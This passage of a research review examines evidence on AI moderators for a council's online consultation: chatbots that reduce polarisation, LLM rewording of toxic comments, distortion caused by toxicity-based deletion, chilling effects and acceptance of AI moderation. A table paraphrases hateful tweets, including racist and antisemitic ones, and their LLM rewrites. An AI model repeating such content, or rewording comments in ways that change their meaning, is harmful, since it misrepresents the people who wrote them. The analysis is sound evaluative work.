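| Warmer feelings | 0.23 | Not reported as a combined figure | 0.55 |

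The chatbot's manner therefore affected people's feelings but not how far their positions moved. Judging by the last row, the blunt chatbot also left people feeling colder towards the other side than the chat about firefighters did, so an argument can move someone towards the other side's position while making them like that side less.

The result for positions is weaker than the table suggests, because the first experiment on its own found no significant differences between its four groups. Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues found no change in positions, but a difference in what the studies compared can explain the apparent conflict. Everyone in their study read an opposing message, and the comparison was between better and worse messages. Hruschka and Appel compared people who had argued about the issue with people who hadn't. Both sets of results are consistent with the idea that sustained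 argument can move people somewhat, and that presenting it more nicely doesn't move them further.

People also copied the chatbot's manner, using more receptive language with a receptive chatbot than with a blunt one. The difference disappeared when they answered another participant's opinion on a different topic, although they did say they were more willing to talk to someone who disagreed with them. A council shouldn't assume that residents who are courteous to its chatbot will be courteous to one another a few minutes later.

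*Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) found less benefit from a gentle manner. The researchers had 527 Americans argue for or against their own view. Of these, 58 wrote essays and the rest talked to a chatbot that was either adversarial or collaborative. The chatbot's style made no significant difference when people argued for their own view, as residents normally do. The collaborative style helped only people arguing against their own view, improving their feelings towards opponents by about a quarter of a standard deviation. An adversarial debater can still be polite, so this was probably a smaller change of manner than Hruschka and Appel's.

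Zhu and colleagues also found that arguing for one's own view with the chatbot lowered support for democratic norms, compared with writing an essay defending that view. The essay group was very small, so the finding needs to be replicated. Still, people may come to like their opponents more while becoming less attached to the rules that protect those opponents, which is a reason not to rely on warm feelings as a measure of success.

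Broader research on political communication suggests that the best approach depends on how divided people already are. *Deepening, Bridging, and Moving Minds in Stressful Times* (Stocker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2025) found that a collaborative mode promoted constructive thinking, but that in-depth reasoning benefited from a different mode. When society was not extremely polarised, information alone changed opinions, whatever the mode of communication. In highly polarised situations, only open communication reached people, which the University of Stuttgart's *Combating polarization with open communication* describes as asking genuine questions without making demands. According to the University of Vienna, open questions had only a small depolarising effect on people with strong conspiratorial views, but no other form of communication had any.

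That is hard to reconcile with the blunt chatbot, which shifted the views of people who averaged about 4 out of 5 for extremity. People may find it easier to concede to a program than to a person, since they don't lose face. If so, the council's program might be able to make arguments that would start a fight if a councillor made them. But Stocker and colleagues' result still favours asking questions over arguing when a moderator can't be sure how people will react to an argument.

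### Whether moving to the centre is a gain

Several of these experiments count it as a success when people with extreme positions become more moderate. Whether this also helps honest disagreement depends on why they moved. A resident who moves to the centre because she found a good objection is still disagreeing honestly, but if she moves because the program seemed to expect it, the council hears a milder view than she holds.

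Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) defend the first interpretation in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*. They argue that deliberation moderates people's views because meeting other perspectives and having to justify their own makes them reflect, without pressure to conform. They also say that AI should not push people towards particular conclusions, and that keeping a discussion civil should not mean suppressing substantive disagreement.

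The Socratic trials give this view some support. The program was told to offer no opinions, and participants felt as much in control as people in the other groups. But feeling in control is weak evidence, because a person steered by leading questions can sincerely report that she made up her own mind.

The effects were concentrated among people who started with little confidence in their position, were easily influenced by political elites and seldom talked to people from the other party. They may have borrowed their opinions from politicians and been examining them for the first time, as Socratic prompts are meant to make people do. Or perhaps people who follow cues from politicians also follow cues from an AI. The abstract measures can't separate these explanations. Nor can the mixed results after a month, because even a considered opinion can wear off when someone returns to the same friends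 and news.

One way to test whether the questions are neutral would be to look at people who start in the middle. If the questions are neutral, some of those people should discover that they have strong reasons and move towards a side. A program that only moves people towards the middle is probably pushing them, even if it never states an opinion.

A position isn't right just because it is in the middle of a scale. Suppose the council's survey runs from no charge to £5. The cleaner's defender and the school's supporter are then both extreme, and £2.50 is the moderate choice. But £2.50 might be too little to keep many cars away from the school and still too much for someone on a cleaner's wages, so both residents could have sound reasons for rejecting it.

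Hruschka and Appel don't consider depolarising a debate a worthwhile goal when one side's position is racist, sexist or otherwise opposed to a democratic constitution. They chose their four issues with this in mind. The polite suggestion that tenants on benefits should stay out of the consultation is a local example. A resident who thinks these tenants have every right to take part doesn't improve the debate by compromising with the person who made the suggestion.

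In the Gemma 4 trial, people who had reflected with the AI changed their opinions before they met their group, whereas the others changed theirs after the discussion. The group may then have had a better conversation about a disagreement that the AI had already changed in private. If the council used such a program, it could ask residents for their position before the program's first question and publish those answers alongside the later ones, so that councillors could see what residents thought before they were asked to reconsider.

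## Which views are lost when hostile comments are removed or reworded?

Publishing residents' first answers wouldn't restore comments that a moderator had already deleted or rewritten. A rude comment may be the only one that mentions the hospital's early shift, though the council would miss little if polite comments made the same points. Subjects that make people angry may also lose more comments than others.

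Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024), in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, tried to measure this loss. They took a random sample of 5 million political tweets posted by a representative group of US users between 2014 and early 2022. They scored each tweet for toxicity with Perspective API, removed every tweet above a chosen score, and compared the remaining tweets with the original collection.

### Measuring a change in content

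The language model BERTweet turned each tweet into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents a point in space. Texts with similar meanings have points close together, so "The first bus comes too late for the early shift" would be near "You can't get to the hospital by bus before seven", and a complaint about litter would be further away. Deleting some of the 5 million tweets can move the centre of this cloud of points or change how widely it spreads.

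The researchers compared the clouds using the Bhattacharyya distance. It starts from a measure of overlap that is 1 when two distributions are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. The distance is minus the natural logarithm of the overlap, so identical clouds are 0 apart. If both clouds are bell-shaped in every direction (multivariate normal), the distance is:

D = ⅛ (m₁ − m₂)ᵀ S⁻¹ (m₁ − m₂) + ½ ln [ det S / √(det S₁ × det S₂) ]

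m₁ and m₂ are the centres of the two clouds. S₁ and S₂ are their covariance matrices, which describe how widely the points spread in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together, and S is the average of S₁ and S₂. The determinant, det, summarises the overall spread in a matrix as one number. The first term grows as the centres move apart, and the second grows as the spreads become less alike.

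Habibi and colleagues print the second term without the logarithm. This is probably a mistake, because two identical clouds would then be 0.5 apart, while the paper correctly gives their distance as 0. *Information Mandala* (2020) derives the formula with the logarithm, and taking minus the logarithm of the overlap given in *Cumulant-free closed-form formulas for some common (dis)similarities between densities* (2020) produces the same formula.

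Suppose, in one dimension, that deletion leaves the average comment unchanged but cuts the variance from 4 to 1. The first term is 0, and the second is ½ ln (2.5 / 2), or about 0.11. The second term makes the distance positive because the debate has narrowed, even though its average is the same.

### Four topics out of 67

Deleting every tweet that scored above 0.8 for toxicity removed 3 percent of the collection. For comparison, the researchers had a program sort the tweets into 67 topics and then deleted whole topics at random, averaging over 25 draws. Deleting four topics changed the content about as much but removed 6 percent of the tweets, so deletion by toxicity caused roughly twice as much distortion per tweet. It caused about a fifth as much distortion as deleting the same number of tweets from the outer edge of the cloud, which produces close to the maximum possible distortion.

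Deleting the same number of tweets at random left the distance at about zero. Random deletion removes around 3 percent of the tweets on every subject, which hardly changes the centre and spread of a collection this large. Deletion by toxicity removes a larger share of the tweets on some subjects than on others. For example, if 10 percent of comments about cleaners are rude but only 2 percent of those about parking are, deleting the rude ones from 1,000 comments on each subject leaves 900 about cleaners and 980 about parking.

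Deletion reduced tweets insulting political figures the most, and it also greatly reduced tweets about racism, Donald Trump and Black Lives Matter. Swearing explains only part of the distortion. When the researchers removed from the embeddings the directions that separated toxic tweets from politer versions of the same tweets, deletion still changed the content substantially, though somewhat less. Results were similar with other embedding models, other toxicity classifiers, and samples of German and Italian tweets.

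The size of the distance is harder to interpret. In the paper, it is about 0.7 for both kinds of deletion, which would mean an overlap of only 0.50. Yet the two collections share 97 percent of their tweets, so their true overlap must be at least 0.98. The formula compares bell-shaped approximations of the clouds, and small differences probably add up across 768 dimensions. The distance is useful for ranking moderation methods, but it doesn't measure the share of opinion lost from a debate.

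Sorting tweets by topic doesn't identify the opinions in them. A tweet about racism might describe an experience of it, accuse a politician of it or express it, and the program would put all three under the same topic. Habibi and colleagues point out that someone could remove one side of a debate from every topic without changing the mix of topics. They found that about 96 percent of the distance between the tweets before and after deletion came from a change in spread, with the remaining tweets less varied. They interpret this as a loss of less common positions, though some of the deleted tweets may have stated common positions in unusual language. A deleted threat also counts towards the distance in the same way as a deleted argument, so a moderator shouldn't aim for a distance of zero.

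These results come from an archive of tweets, where nobody can react to a deletion. On a live site, some people would learn to make the same point without the insult, some would stop posting, and others might speak more freely once the abuse had gone. Facebook's deletions, for example, changed what people wrote afterwards. Habibi and colleagues deliberately left out these reactions to isolate the direct effect of deletion, so the eventual loss could be smaller or larger than their estimate. Twitter had already moderated the tweets, so the simulation measures the effect of extra filtering.

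### When the claim goes with the insult

Habibi and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini (July 2024 version) reword every tweet that scored above 0.5 for toxicity, with instructions to change as little as possible and preserve the content, style and tone. The average toxicity score of these tweets fell from 0.71 to 0.26, and replacing the originals distorted the collection less than deleting them did. The advantage was small for the most toxic tweets, many of which were only insults, and it grew as the threshold came down. Rewording hardly changed the content of tweets about education or voting, but it distorted those about racism and the police much more.

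The paper prints five tweets with their new versions. The table paraphrases them.

| Original tweet | GPT-4o-mini's version | What happened to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Swears at the 60 million "so-called Americans" who voted for something racist and hateful | Strongly disagrees with them | The accusation of racism survives |
| Calls the Mexican government pigs who are ruining a beautiful country | Says the government is making poor choices and ruining the country | The accusation survives in a weaker form |
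| Accuses the prophet Muhammad of child abuse, rape and murder | Says that people have described him in various ways, some of them controversial | Every accusation has gone |
| Sarcastically thanks the Auschwitz museum for its hospitality to Jews, and curses Jews | Gives the same thanks and mentions "strong feelings about this topic" | The curse has gone, but the sarcasm and a hashtag admiring Hitler remain |
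| Suggests putting gay people, Black people, Mexicans and "uneducated" women who use birth control on an island | Makes the same suggestion with more respectful names for the groups | Only the word "uneducated" has gone |

The rewording in the third example removes the writer's accusation, which a Muslim reader could have rebutted, and leaves no claim that anyone could dispute. A site might have good reason to delete the original, but publishing the new version under the writer's name attributes to him a bland remark he never made.

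The last two examples show the opposite failure, in which GPT-4o-mini kept the intolerance but made it more polite. Both new versions would be harder for a toxicity filter to catch. On the council's page, such a program might turn a crude attack on tenants who receive benefits into a polite suggestion that they stay out of the consultation. Habibi and colleagues accept that some posts can't be salvaged. Five chosen examples can't show how often either failure happens, but they show that an instruction to preserve the content isn't enough to prevent it.

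More recent models have made similar mistakes. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave 86 student essays about self-driving cars, each with an expert's feedback, to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The models changed the essays' meaning significantly even when asked only to correct the grammar. One student had argued that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because the benefits didn't outweigh the drawbacks. When correcting the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits, but still concluded that America wasn't ready.

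Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o-mini. Those who relied on it heavily produced nearly 70 percent more essays that took no side. They chose how much to use it, so people without a firm opinion may have relied on it more. Still, a moderator that offered residents whole drafts could make a town seem more undecided than it is.

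Rewording may also remove the reasons people give in their stories. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) finds that language models rewriting personal narratives replaced explicit reasoning with more abstract reflection, and that instructions to preserve the writer's voice only partly helped. The hospital cleaner wrote that she walked to work in the dark "because there is no bus". If a program changed this to a general remark about the challenges of winter commuting, the council would not learn about the missing bus, which is the one thing in her account it could act on.

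### Checking that the meaning survives

Habibi and colleagues compared the originals with the new versions using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. The average was 0.97, where 1 means exactly the same direction. But elsewhere in the paper they argue that features common to nearly all texts strongly shape such comparisons. Interpreting the 0.97 requires knowing how two tweets that contradict each other on the same subject score, which the paper doesn't report.

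The Bhattacharyya distance also can't show whether rewording preserves each person's position, because it compares whole collections of comments. Suppose 50 residents rudely support the charge and 50 rudely oppose it, and a faulty program makes every comment polite but reverses its position. The page would still have 50 comments on each side, so the distance might be small even though the program had misrepresented everyone.

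To check this properly, someone has to decide beforehand what must be kept, then compare the comments one at a time. For "a rotten way to treat the cleaners", the things to keep are the writer's opposition to the charge, her reason (it is unfair to the cleaners) and the strength of her objection. Strength is easy to overlook. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), researchers told language models to rewrite claims in several ways, including in a more cautious tone, while preserving the underlying meaning, and then had people check the results. A cautious version can keep every fact and still make the writer sound less certain than she is.

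The council could show the original comments to one group of readers and the reworded ones to another, without telling either group which version it had. Both would answer the same questions about what the writer wants, why, whom she blames and how sure she is. A third group should also read the originals, since even two groups given identical comments will disagree a little. Disagreement between readers of the original and reworded comments would count against the program only if it exceeded that level.

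The sample of rewordings needs to be large and to cover the subjects that make people angriest. If readers checked 100 rewordings and found no lost claims, as many as 3 percent of all rewordings could still lose one. Finding no losses in comments about parking would also be weak evidence about comments on race or policing, where GPT-4o-mini did worst.

Even a program that passed would need the writer's approval for each change. It should also flag any comment it can't make polite without changing the meaning. The writer could then revise the comment herself, or a human moderator could decide whether it breaks the rules.

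### Less hostile, but further apart?

Since ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, people have been able to use it to reword their political comments before posting them. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* reports that hostility on Reddit fell and ideological distance grew after the release. It covers 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people on r/politics, the site's largest political forum.

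The researchers measured political slant from -1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative), using phrases that Democrats and Republicans favoured in Congress in 2021. They compared the three months before and after ChatGPT's release, then subtracted the change around the same date a year earlier to allow for seasonal patterns. This method, difference-in-differences, assumes that without ChatGPT, slant would have changed by the same amount in both years. The table shows the two years separately, while the paper's headline results combine them.

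| | Change after 30 November 2021 | Change after 30 November 2022 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slant, liberal-leaning authors | +0.0029 | -0.0001 | -0.0030 |
| Slant, conservative-leaning authors | -0.0029 | -0.0003 | +0.0026 |
| Hostility, liberal-leaning authors | -0.0002 | -0.0041 | -0.0039 |
| Hostility, conservative-leaning authors | -0.0002 | -0.0045 | -0.0043 |

The two sides barely moved after ChatGPT's release, although the last column may look as if they moved apart. Almost all of the difference comes from the year before, when both groups moved towards the centre. The researchers acknowledge that they found a departure from that earlier trend, not an absolute divergence.

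That earlier trend may result from how the researchers classified people. They labelled commenters liberal- or conservative-leaning from comments written between June and the start of December 2021, which includes the three "before" months of the comparison year. If someone happened to write about voting rights several times that October, the researchers would label her liberal, and her slant would appear to drift towards the centre when she moved on to other subjects in January. This regression to the mean would have affected the 2021 comparison much more than the 2022 one, and so could create the appearance of polarisation.

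Two other results fit this explanation. The effect was largest among commenters with the most extreme labels, and larger among those who commented less often, whose labels rested on fewer comments. The researchers attribute the second pattern to AI use, because the less active commenters' comments also became longer and more machine-like relative to the year before. But that result also depends on the comparison year. After ChatGPT's release, these people's comments stayed about the same length, and the researchers' detector rated the comments slightly more likely to be human. Sorting commenters by what they wrote before September 2021, and adding more comparison years, would give a much better test.

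The detector is a weak basis for any conclusion about who used AI. OpenAI released it in 2019, and it gave the average comment only a 28.6 percent chance of being human, although three of the four periods studied came before ChatGPT existed. The researchers labelled the lowest-scoring 30 percent of comments as AI-assisted. They print one comment that its author said came from ChatGPT, but it scored 0.13, so their method would probably label it human-written. They found that human-written comments also became less hostile, but some of those comments may have come from ChatGPT.

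The fall in hostility itself is more credible, because it happened in 2022 and the researchers hadn't sorted people by hostility. But toxicity scores fell by only about 0.03 standard deviations, or about 1 percent of their average. The researchers equate this with moving a typical comment to the 20th percentile, but half of all comments scored 0.003 or less, so a tiny change in score can move a comment many percentiles. People may also have calmed down after the US midterm elections, which were on 8 November 2022, within the "before" period. The study is reasonable evidence that the forum became very slightly more civil, but poor evidence that ChatGPT caused this or drove the two sides apart.

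A fall in hostility doesn't by itself show that a debate has become healthier. A council that judged its page by average toxicity would record an improvement if residents settled a quarrel, but also if the angriest ones left or a program turned their accusations into remarks about strong feelings. Habibi and colleagues draw a related lesson from economics, that an organisation with two goals that can measure only one will put its effort into that one.

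Their distance could serve as the second measurement on a large platform, but not on the council's page, where 1,000 comments are too few to estimate spread in 768 dimensions. The council could more simply have one person read the flagged comments and list every reason that appears nowhere else on the page. At a threshold of 0.7, the invented classifier described earlier would flag 115 comments, few enough to read in an afternoon.

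## Who stops speaking under each kind of intervention?

A council officer who reads the flagged comments can keep a reason that the program would have deleted, but cannot recover one that a resident decided not to post. Chilling effects, in which people keep permitted comments to themselves, are hard to measure because a withheld comment leaves no record. The Loop's *Online toxicity and political equality*, an article about the abuse of politicians, warns that the most worrying effects may be private harassment and pre-emptive self-censorship, which observational data cannot capture.

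A fall in posting is ambiguous. If the page loses 50 comments after the tone moderator starts work, all 50 might have been insults. Nearly all the drafts that Twitter users cancelled after a prompt, for example, were probably toxic. The effect of Facebook's deletions is harder to interpret. In short threads, about 12 of every 13 comments that people didn't post after a deletion would not have broken any rule that Facebook enforced. Some people may have kept quiet because they feared deletion, while others may have had nothing to reply to once the provocative comment was gone.

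### Fear of the moderator and fear of other users

Residents can be afraid of the moderator or of each other, and a tone rule may increase the first fear while relieving the second. A simple model shows how. Suppose a resident posts only if

b > c + ps + qh

Here b is what speaking is worth to a potential commenter, and c is the effort of writing. The chance that the moderator acts against her comment is p, and s is how much that would bother her. The chance of a hostile reply is q, and h is how much that would hurt. *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* (Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) cites a related theory by Timur Kuran, in which speakers weigh their material interests, their reputation and their need to say what they really think.

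The table gives the total burden of posting for three invented residents, each with b = 10 and s = 20. The tone moderator halves the chance of a hostile reply from 0.4 to 0.2. It also creates a chance of deletion, which is 0.1 for the parent and the porter but 0.4 for the driver, because classifiers can mistake the driver's dialect for toxicity. Requiring a reason adds 1 to the effort of writing for the parent and the driver, and 5 for the porter.

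| Resident | No moderator | Tone moderator | Compulsory reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parent who dreads insults (c = 3, h = 20) | 11, silent | 9, posts | 12, silent |
| A driver who writes in dialect (c = 3, h = 5) | 5, posts | 12, silent | 6, posts |
| A porter who writes in his second language (c = 6, h = 5) | 8, posts | 9, posts | 13, silent |

Two of the three residents post with no moderator, and two post with the tone moderator, but the parent has started posting and the driver has stopped. A council that only counted comments would miss this change. Requiring a reason silences the porter and does not help the parent. An optional question would burden the porter less, if he felt free to ignore it. We would need evidence to know how many residents resemble each of these three.

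### What people do after a removal

The best early evidence on fear of the moderator comes from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Human moderators remove comments that are hostile or that lack substance, such as a bare joke or link. They usually reply with the reason and explain how to appeal. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) examines 22,788 removals between January 2015 and March 2018.

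Comparing people's behaviour before and after a removal can mislead, because someone who has just lost her temper may calm down anyway. The researchers got round this by using the moderators' slowness. In about 40 percent of cases, a comment stayed up for more than two hours before a moderator removed it. The method had three steps:

1. They found people who posted again during that delay, when they had broken a rule but not yet faced a sanction.
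2. They compared that comment with the same person's first comment after the removal.
3. They matched each person with someone whose comment stayed up slightly longer, and measured how that second person's behaviour changed over the same interval. That change could not be a response to a removal, which hadn't happened yet.

After a removal, people broke the rules less often in their next comment than the matched comparison would predict, both in the discussion where the removal happened (1,139 matched pairs) and elsewhere on the forum (775 pairs). Their swearing did not change significantly, and the researchers found no reliable effect on how often these people persuaded anyone. The removals therefore seem to have taught people to follow the rules in the short term, without making them noticeably more polite or better at arguing.

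All these people had stayed. But members of ChangeMyView were somewhat more likely to stop posting if moderators had removed one of their comments, even after the researchers accounted for earlier activity. This suggests a chilling effect but doesn't prove one, because people who break rules may be more likely to leave anyway. Srinivasan and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the forum had lost troublemakers or useful contributors. And they grouped removals for hostility with removals for lack of substance, so the council can't learn from their study whether people react worse to being told they were rude or that they said nothing of substance.

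Explaining removals may reduce the number of users who stop posting. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed Reddit users whose posts had been removed, and found that those who had received an explanation or read the community's guidelines were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) linked the explanations in a sample of 32 million posts to what users did next, and concluded that an educational approach can improve a community more than a punitive one. Neither study assigned explanations at random, though, so moderators may have given them to the more promising users.

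A removal can also discourage people who only see it. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2023) covers 85.5 million posts by 5.9 million users of two large Reddit forums over 13 months. People who saw an explanation under somebody else's removed post later posted more than similar users who hadn't seen one. So explanations don't seem to deter most onlookers, although a few could still have decided not to post even as the average rose.

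### Newer work on self-censorship

*Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (Zhao, Yang and Bernstein, 2025) is a more recent study of the comments people don't write. It used GPT-4 to propose controversial topics and two opposing views on each, then had active Reddit users check that the topics suited their forums. Another 58 users, from twelve political forums, said which view they held and whether they thought most members shared it, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to post it. The analysis left out any view that the participant thought the forum shouldn't allow, so it covers the kind of permitted speech that a chilling effect suppresses.

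Participants were unlikely to post 72.1 percent of the views they thought only a minority held. But they were also unlikely to post about half of the views they thought most members shared, so much of this silence has other causes. The difference of roughly 20 to 25 percentage points is a better measure of how much a hostile climate of opinion discourages people from posting. (It is a range because the paper gives both 47.2 and 52.8 percent as the share of majority views that people would post.)

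People were less willing to post minority views in forums where moderators removed more posts, although the researchers had expected more removals to make people with those views feel safer. For each standard deviation increase in the removal rate, willingness to post a minority view was about 0.27 points lower, while willingness to post a majority view hardly differed. One possible reason is that users who don't know why a post disappeared blame the moderators' politics. People were more willing to post minority views in forums they considered diverse.

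Twelve forums is a small sample for this comparison, and the forums differ in many ways besides moderation. The strictest, ChangeMyView, removed 41.5 percent of posts, but it has rules about substance as well as tone, so tone rules alone can't explain the pattern. Zhao and colleagues also didn't separate automated removals from human ones. Their result gives the council a reason to test whether its program discourages opponents of the majority view, but doesn't show that it would.

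Larger datasets don't solve the problem. *Who, Why, and How* covers 11.8 million moderation events involving 9.3 million Reddit users between 2021 and 2025, and examines how the source of moderation, the type of violation and the wording together affect what users do next. Those totals imply that at least seven in ten users appear only once. They may have learned the rule or given up on the forum, and people who read the rules and never posted don't appear at all.

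### Relief from hostility

Posting rules can also draw people into a discussion. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) describes an experiment on r/science, a Reddit forum that then had 13.5 million subscribers and whose moderators were removing about half of newcomers' comments. For 29 days in August and September 2016, software posted the rules at the top of randomly chosen discussions. The final analysis, published in 2019, included 2,190 of them. According to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, readers saw a message that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, medical advice and anything off-topic, and that 1,200 moderators encouraged respectful discussion.

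Posting the rules increased the number of comments from newcomers by 70 percent on average. It also raised the chance that a newcomer's comment would comply with the rules by about 8 percentage points, from 52.5 percent. By a rough calculation, for every 100 comments newcomers would have written without the posted rules, they would have written 170 with them. The number of comments moderators allowed would have risen from about 52 to 104, and the number they removed from about 48 to 66, which meant more work for them.

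This is the strongest evidence that clear rules needn't reduce participation overall, but they may still have deterred some people. If 30 people read the message and left while 100 others joined because of it, the total would still have risen by 70. The software could track only accounts that commented, so Matias couldn't tell whether the message had changed how people behaved or which people took part. The rule was also only partly about tone, since a polite joke broke it.

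Studies of hostility without such rules suggest that it does silence some people. In *Toxic behavior silences online political conversations*, Juncosa, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) analysed about 32 million YouTube comments on videos from six US news outlets, from September 2020 to April 2021. They scored the comments with Perspective API and used a hidden Markov model to infer unobserved states from changes in users' behaviour. They found a state in which users commented less, which they consider consistent with silence caused by toxicity. But users in that state were also more likely to post something toxic, so the state doesn't simply represent polite people driven away by rude ones.

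*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025; still being revised in May 2026) reports a field experiment on hiding toxic content. The researchers asked 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube to install a browser extension, which hid toxic content from a random selection of them for six weeks (ProMarket, *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media*, 2025). These users spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements, and their own posts became less toxic. A separate survey experiment suggested that toxicity arouses curiosity.

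On Nextdoor, by contrast, members with a filter read and posted as before, perhaps because they had seen few offensive posts to begin with.

Hostility may still discourage participation, despite both results. A quarrel may keep someone on a page longer yet make her less willing to join in. The browser extension changed only what its user saw, so strangers could still attack her if she posted an opinion. The experiment therefore couldn't test whether people speak up when everyone around them is more polite.

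### Silent members and prolific ones

Oswald and colleagues came closer to observing who stayed silent, because they knew who belonged to each forum. They recruited 520 Americans and randomly assigned them to six private Reddit forums to discuss 20 political issues between 10 June and 5 July 2024. They surveyed everyone weekly, including people who never commented. In total, 331 participants wrote 5,819 comments.

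The analysis separated whether people commented from how much the commenters wrote. People who wrote nothing were more likely to describe the discussions as toxic, polarised and disrespectful. Among people who did comment, those who saw the discussions that way wrote more. The most prolific members may therefore be people who aren't put off by hostility, or who even enjoy it. If the council asked only its most active residents whether the page was too rude to use, it would miss any residents whom the rudeness had kept from commenting.

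How toxic people think a discussion is matters here, as well as the insults in it. A group's toxicity, as measured by Perspective API, correlated only weakly (0.15) with how toxic its members thought it was. Two residents can read the same thread and disagree about how safe it is to post. The link between perceived toxicity and silence is only a correlation. Some people may have stayed out because the discussion seemed hostile, while others may have thought it hostile because they never took part.

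The experiment also tried two remedies, each in two of the six forums. One offered people $2 for each day they wrote a serious comment, which made participation somewhat more equal. The other reminded people to be civil and switched on some of Reddit's automatic filters. It had no detectable effect on who took part or how toxic the comments were. Toxicity averaged only 0.11, so there was little to improve, and with two forums per condition the experiment could detect only a large effect. Oswald and colleagues think that enforcing the rules might have worked better than announcing them, but they didn't test this.

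### The cost of giving reasons

Asking for reasons doesn't reduce anyone's fear of insults, and it makes taking part harder. The resident has to take time to answer and find words that other people will recognise as a reason. She also becomes easier to contradict. "Please scrap the charge" contains no factual claim to correct, but once she mentions the first bus, a neighbour with a timetable can tell her she is wrong.

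Some indirect evidence suggests that high standards discourage people from commenting. An early analysis by Matias (2016) included 24 question-and-answer sessions with prominent scientists, which he left out of the final study. The message above these sessions was longer than the one above ordinary discussions, contained more instructions and told students and academics how to get a label showing their expertise. It reduced newcomers' comments by about 65 percent, although the shorter message had increased them.

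That is a large effect, but with so few sessions the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 10 to 86 percent. Matias hadn't planned this comparison, and he suggests several explanations. People may have concluded from the emphasis on expertise that the forum wasn't for them, or the long message may have pushed the discussion down the screen. The message may also have put off people who only wanted upvotes, and losing them could have improved the conversation. In any case, the message contained no request to justify an opinion.

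A high standard of discussion can discourage people from commenting, even when no moderator sets it. In Oswald and colleagues' forums, participants wrote much longer comments than they usually did on Reddit. Several said that they had nothing to add, and some felt "intimidated by the sophistication" of the discussion. A reasoning moderator that improved the comments on the council's page might have the same effect. If early residents answered its questions at length, later ones might decide that "I can't get to work without my car" wasn't good enough to post.

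Education did not significantly predict who stayed silent in those forums. But the participants had more schooling than average and were very interested in politics, so the result is weak evidence about residents who left school early. The intellectual humility trial doesn't resolve this question either, because its analysis excluded people who quit.

None of these studies randomly assigned some people to be asked for a reason and then compared the effect on participation across levels of education, spare time or fluency in the language. They therefore give the council no grounds for assuming that such requests are harmless to the residents who would find them hardest to answer.

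AI could make answering easier by translating for the porter or turning a spoken account into text. People use help when they have it, as most participants did with the feedback button that Møller and colleagues tested. But those participants had already joined a discussion, so this doesn't show whether help would keep someone from leaving. Some might take an offer of help as a sign that their own words weren't acceptable. To find out, the council could offer the same question with and without translation or dictation, and compare how many people with limited English finish a comment.

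### Counting people who never post

The studies measured different things, and each measure leaves somebody out.

| Study | What the researchers measured | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Rule-breaking and other behaviour among people who returned after a removal | People who left, or who never dared to post |
| Matias | Newcomers' comments, and the share that moderators allowed | Newcomers who read the rules and went away |
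| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | Time spent, advertisements seen, and the toxicity of users' own posts | People whom hostility had already driven off the platforms |
| Oswald and colleagues | Whether each member commented, and how often | People who would never join a political forum |
| Zhao and colleagues | How likely people said they were to post | Whether they would really have posted |

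Unlike these researchers, the council knows who lives in the town, so it could write to a random sample of households. Each would get a link to one of three versions of the page, with no moderator, a tone prompt or a request for a reason. For each version, the council could count how many people opened the page, began a comment, posted it and came back. It could also send a short private survey to everyone in the sample, including those who posted nothing. The survey would ask for their view of the charge, and whether they had held anything back because of the moderator, the other residents or the effort of commenting.

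If opponents of the charge gave half of the private answers but made up only a third of the people commenting, the page would underrepresent them. Supporters might care more about the issue, so this gap alone wouldn't prove that the moderator had silenced opponents. But if the gap was wider under one version of the page than under the others, the moderator would be the likely cause of the difference, because the versions were assigned at random.

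The council could also let residents register a view without writing anything. Participants in Zhao and colleagues' study said they would upvote 53.3 percent of the minority views they were unwilling to post, probably because upvoting on Reddit is anonymous. An anonymous "I agree" button would let the porter support the comment about the early shift, but it wouldn't help him if nobody else had posted his reason.

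A small trial could easily miss a chilling effect. Suppose 10 percent of the people who open the page normally post, and a request for reasons reduces this to 8 percent, so that one in five people who would have posted no longer do. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop, the council would need about 3,200 people in each group, and more if it wanted separate results for residents with little schooling. If it tested only 300 in each group and found no significant difference, it would have learned almost nothing about whether the request stops people from posting.

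## Do people accept an AI in either role?

Residents may stay off the council's page because of insults, the effort of giving reasons, or learning that an AI runs it. The last reason concerns whether people see the AI as legitimate, since they can reject a fair program and be content with one that quietly favours their side.

### Joining a discussion that an AI helps to run

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 adults in Germany between 11 and 18 February 2025. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in an online discussion, from a set of 12 that included summarising contributions, checking facts and flagging disruptive behaviour. The survey randomly attributed three of the six to AI tools and three to human moderators. Nobody used an AI system, so people were reacting to the idea of AI rather than to a particular model.

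| Share above the midpoint of the scale | Human moderators | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in taking part | 47.4% | 40.0% |
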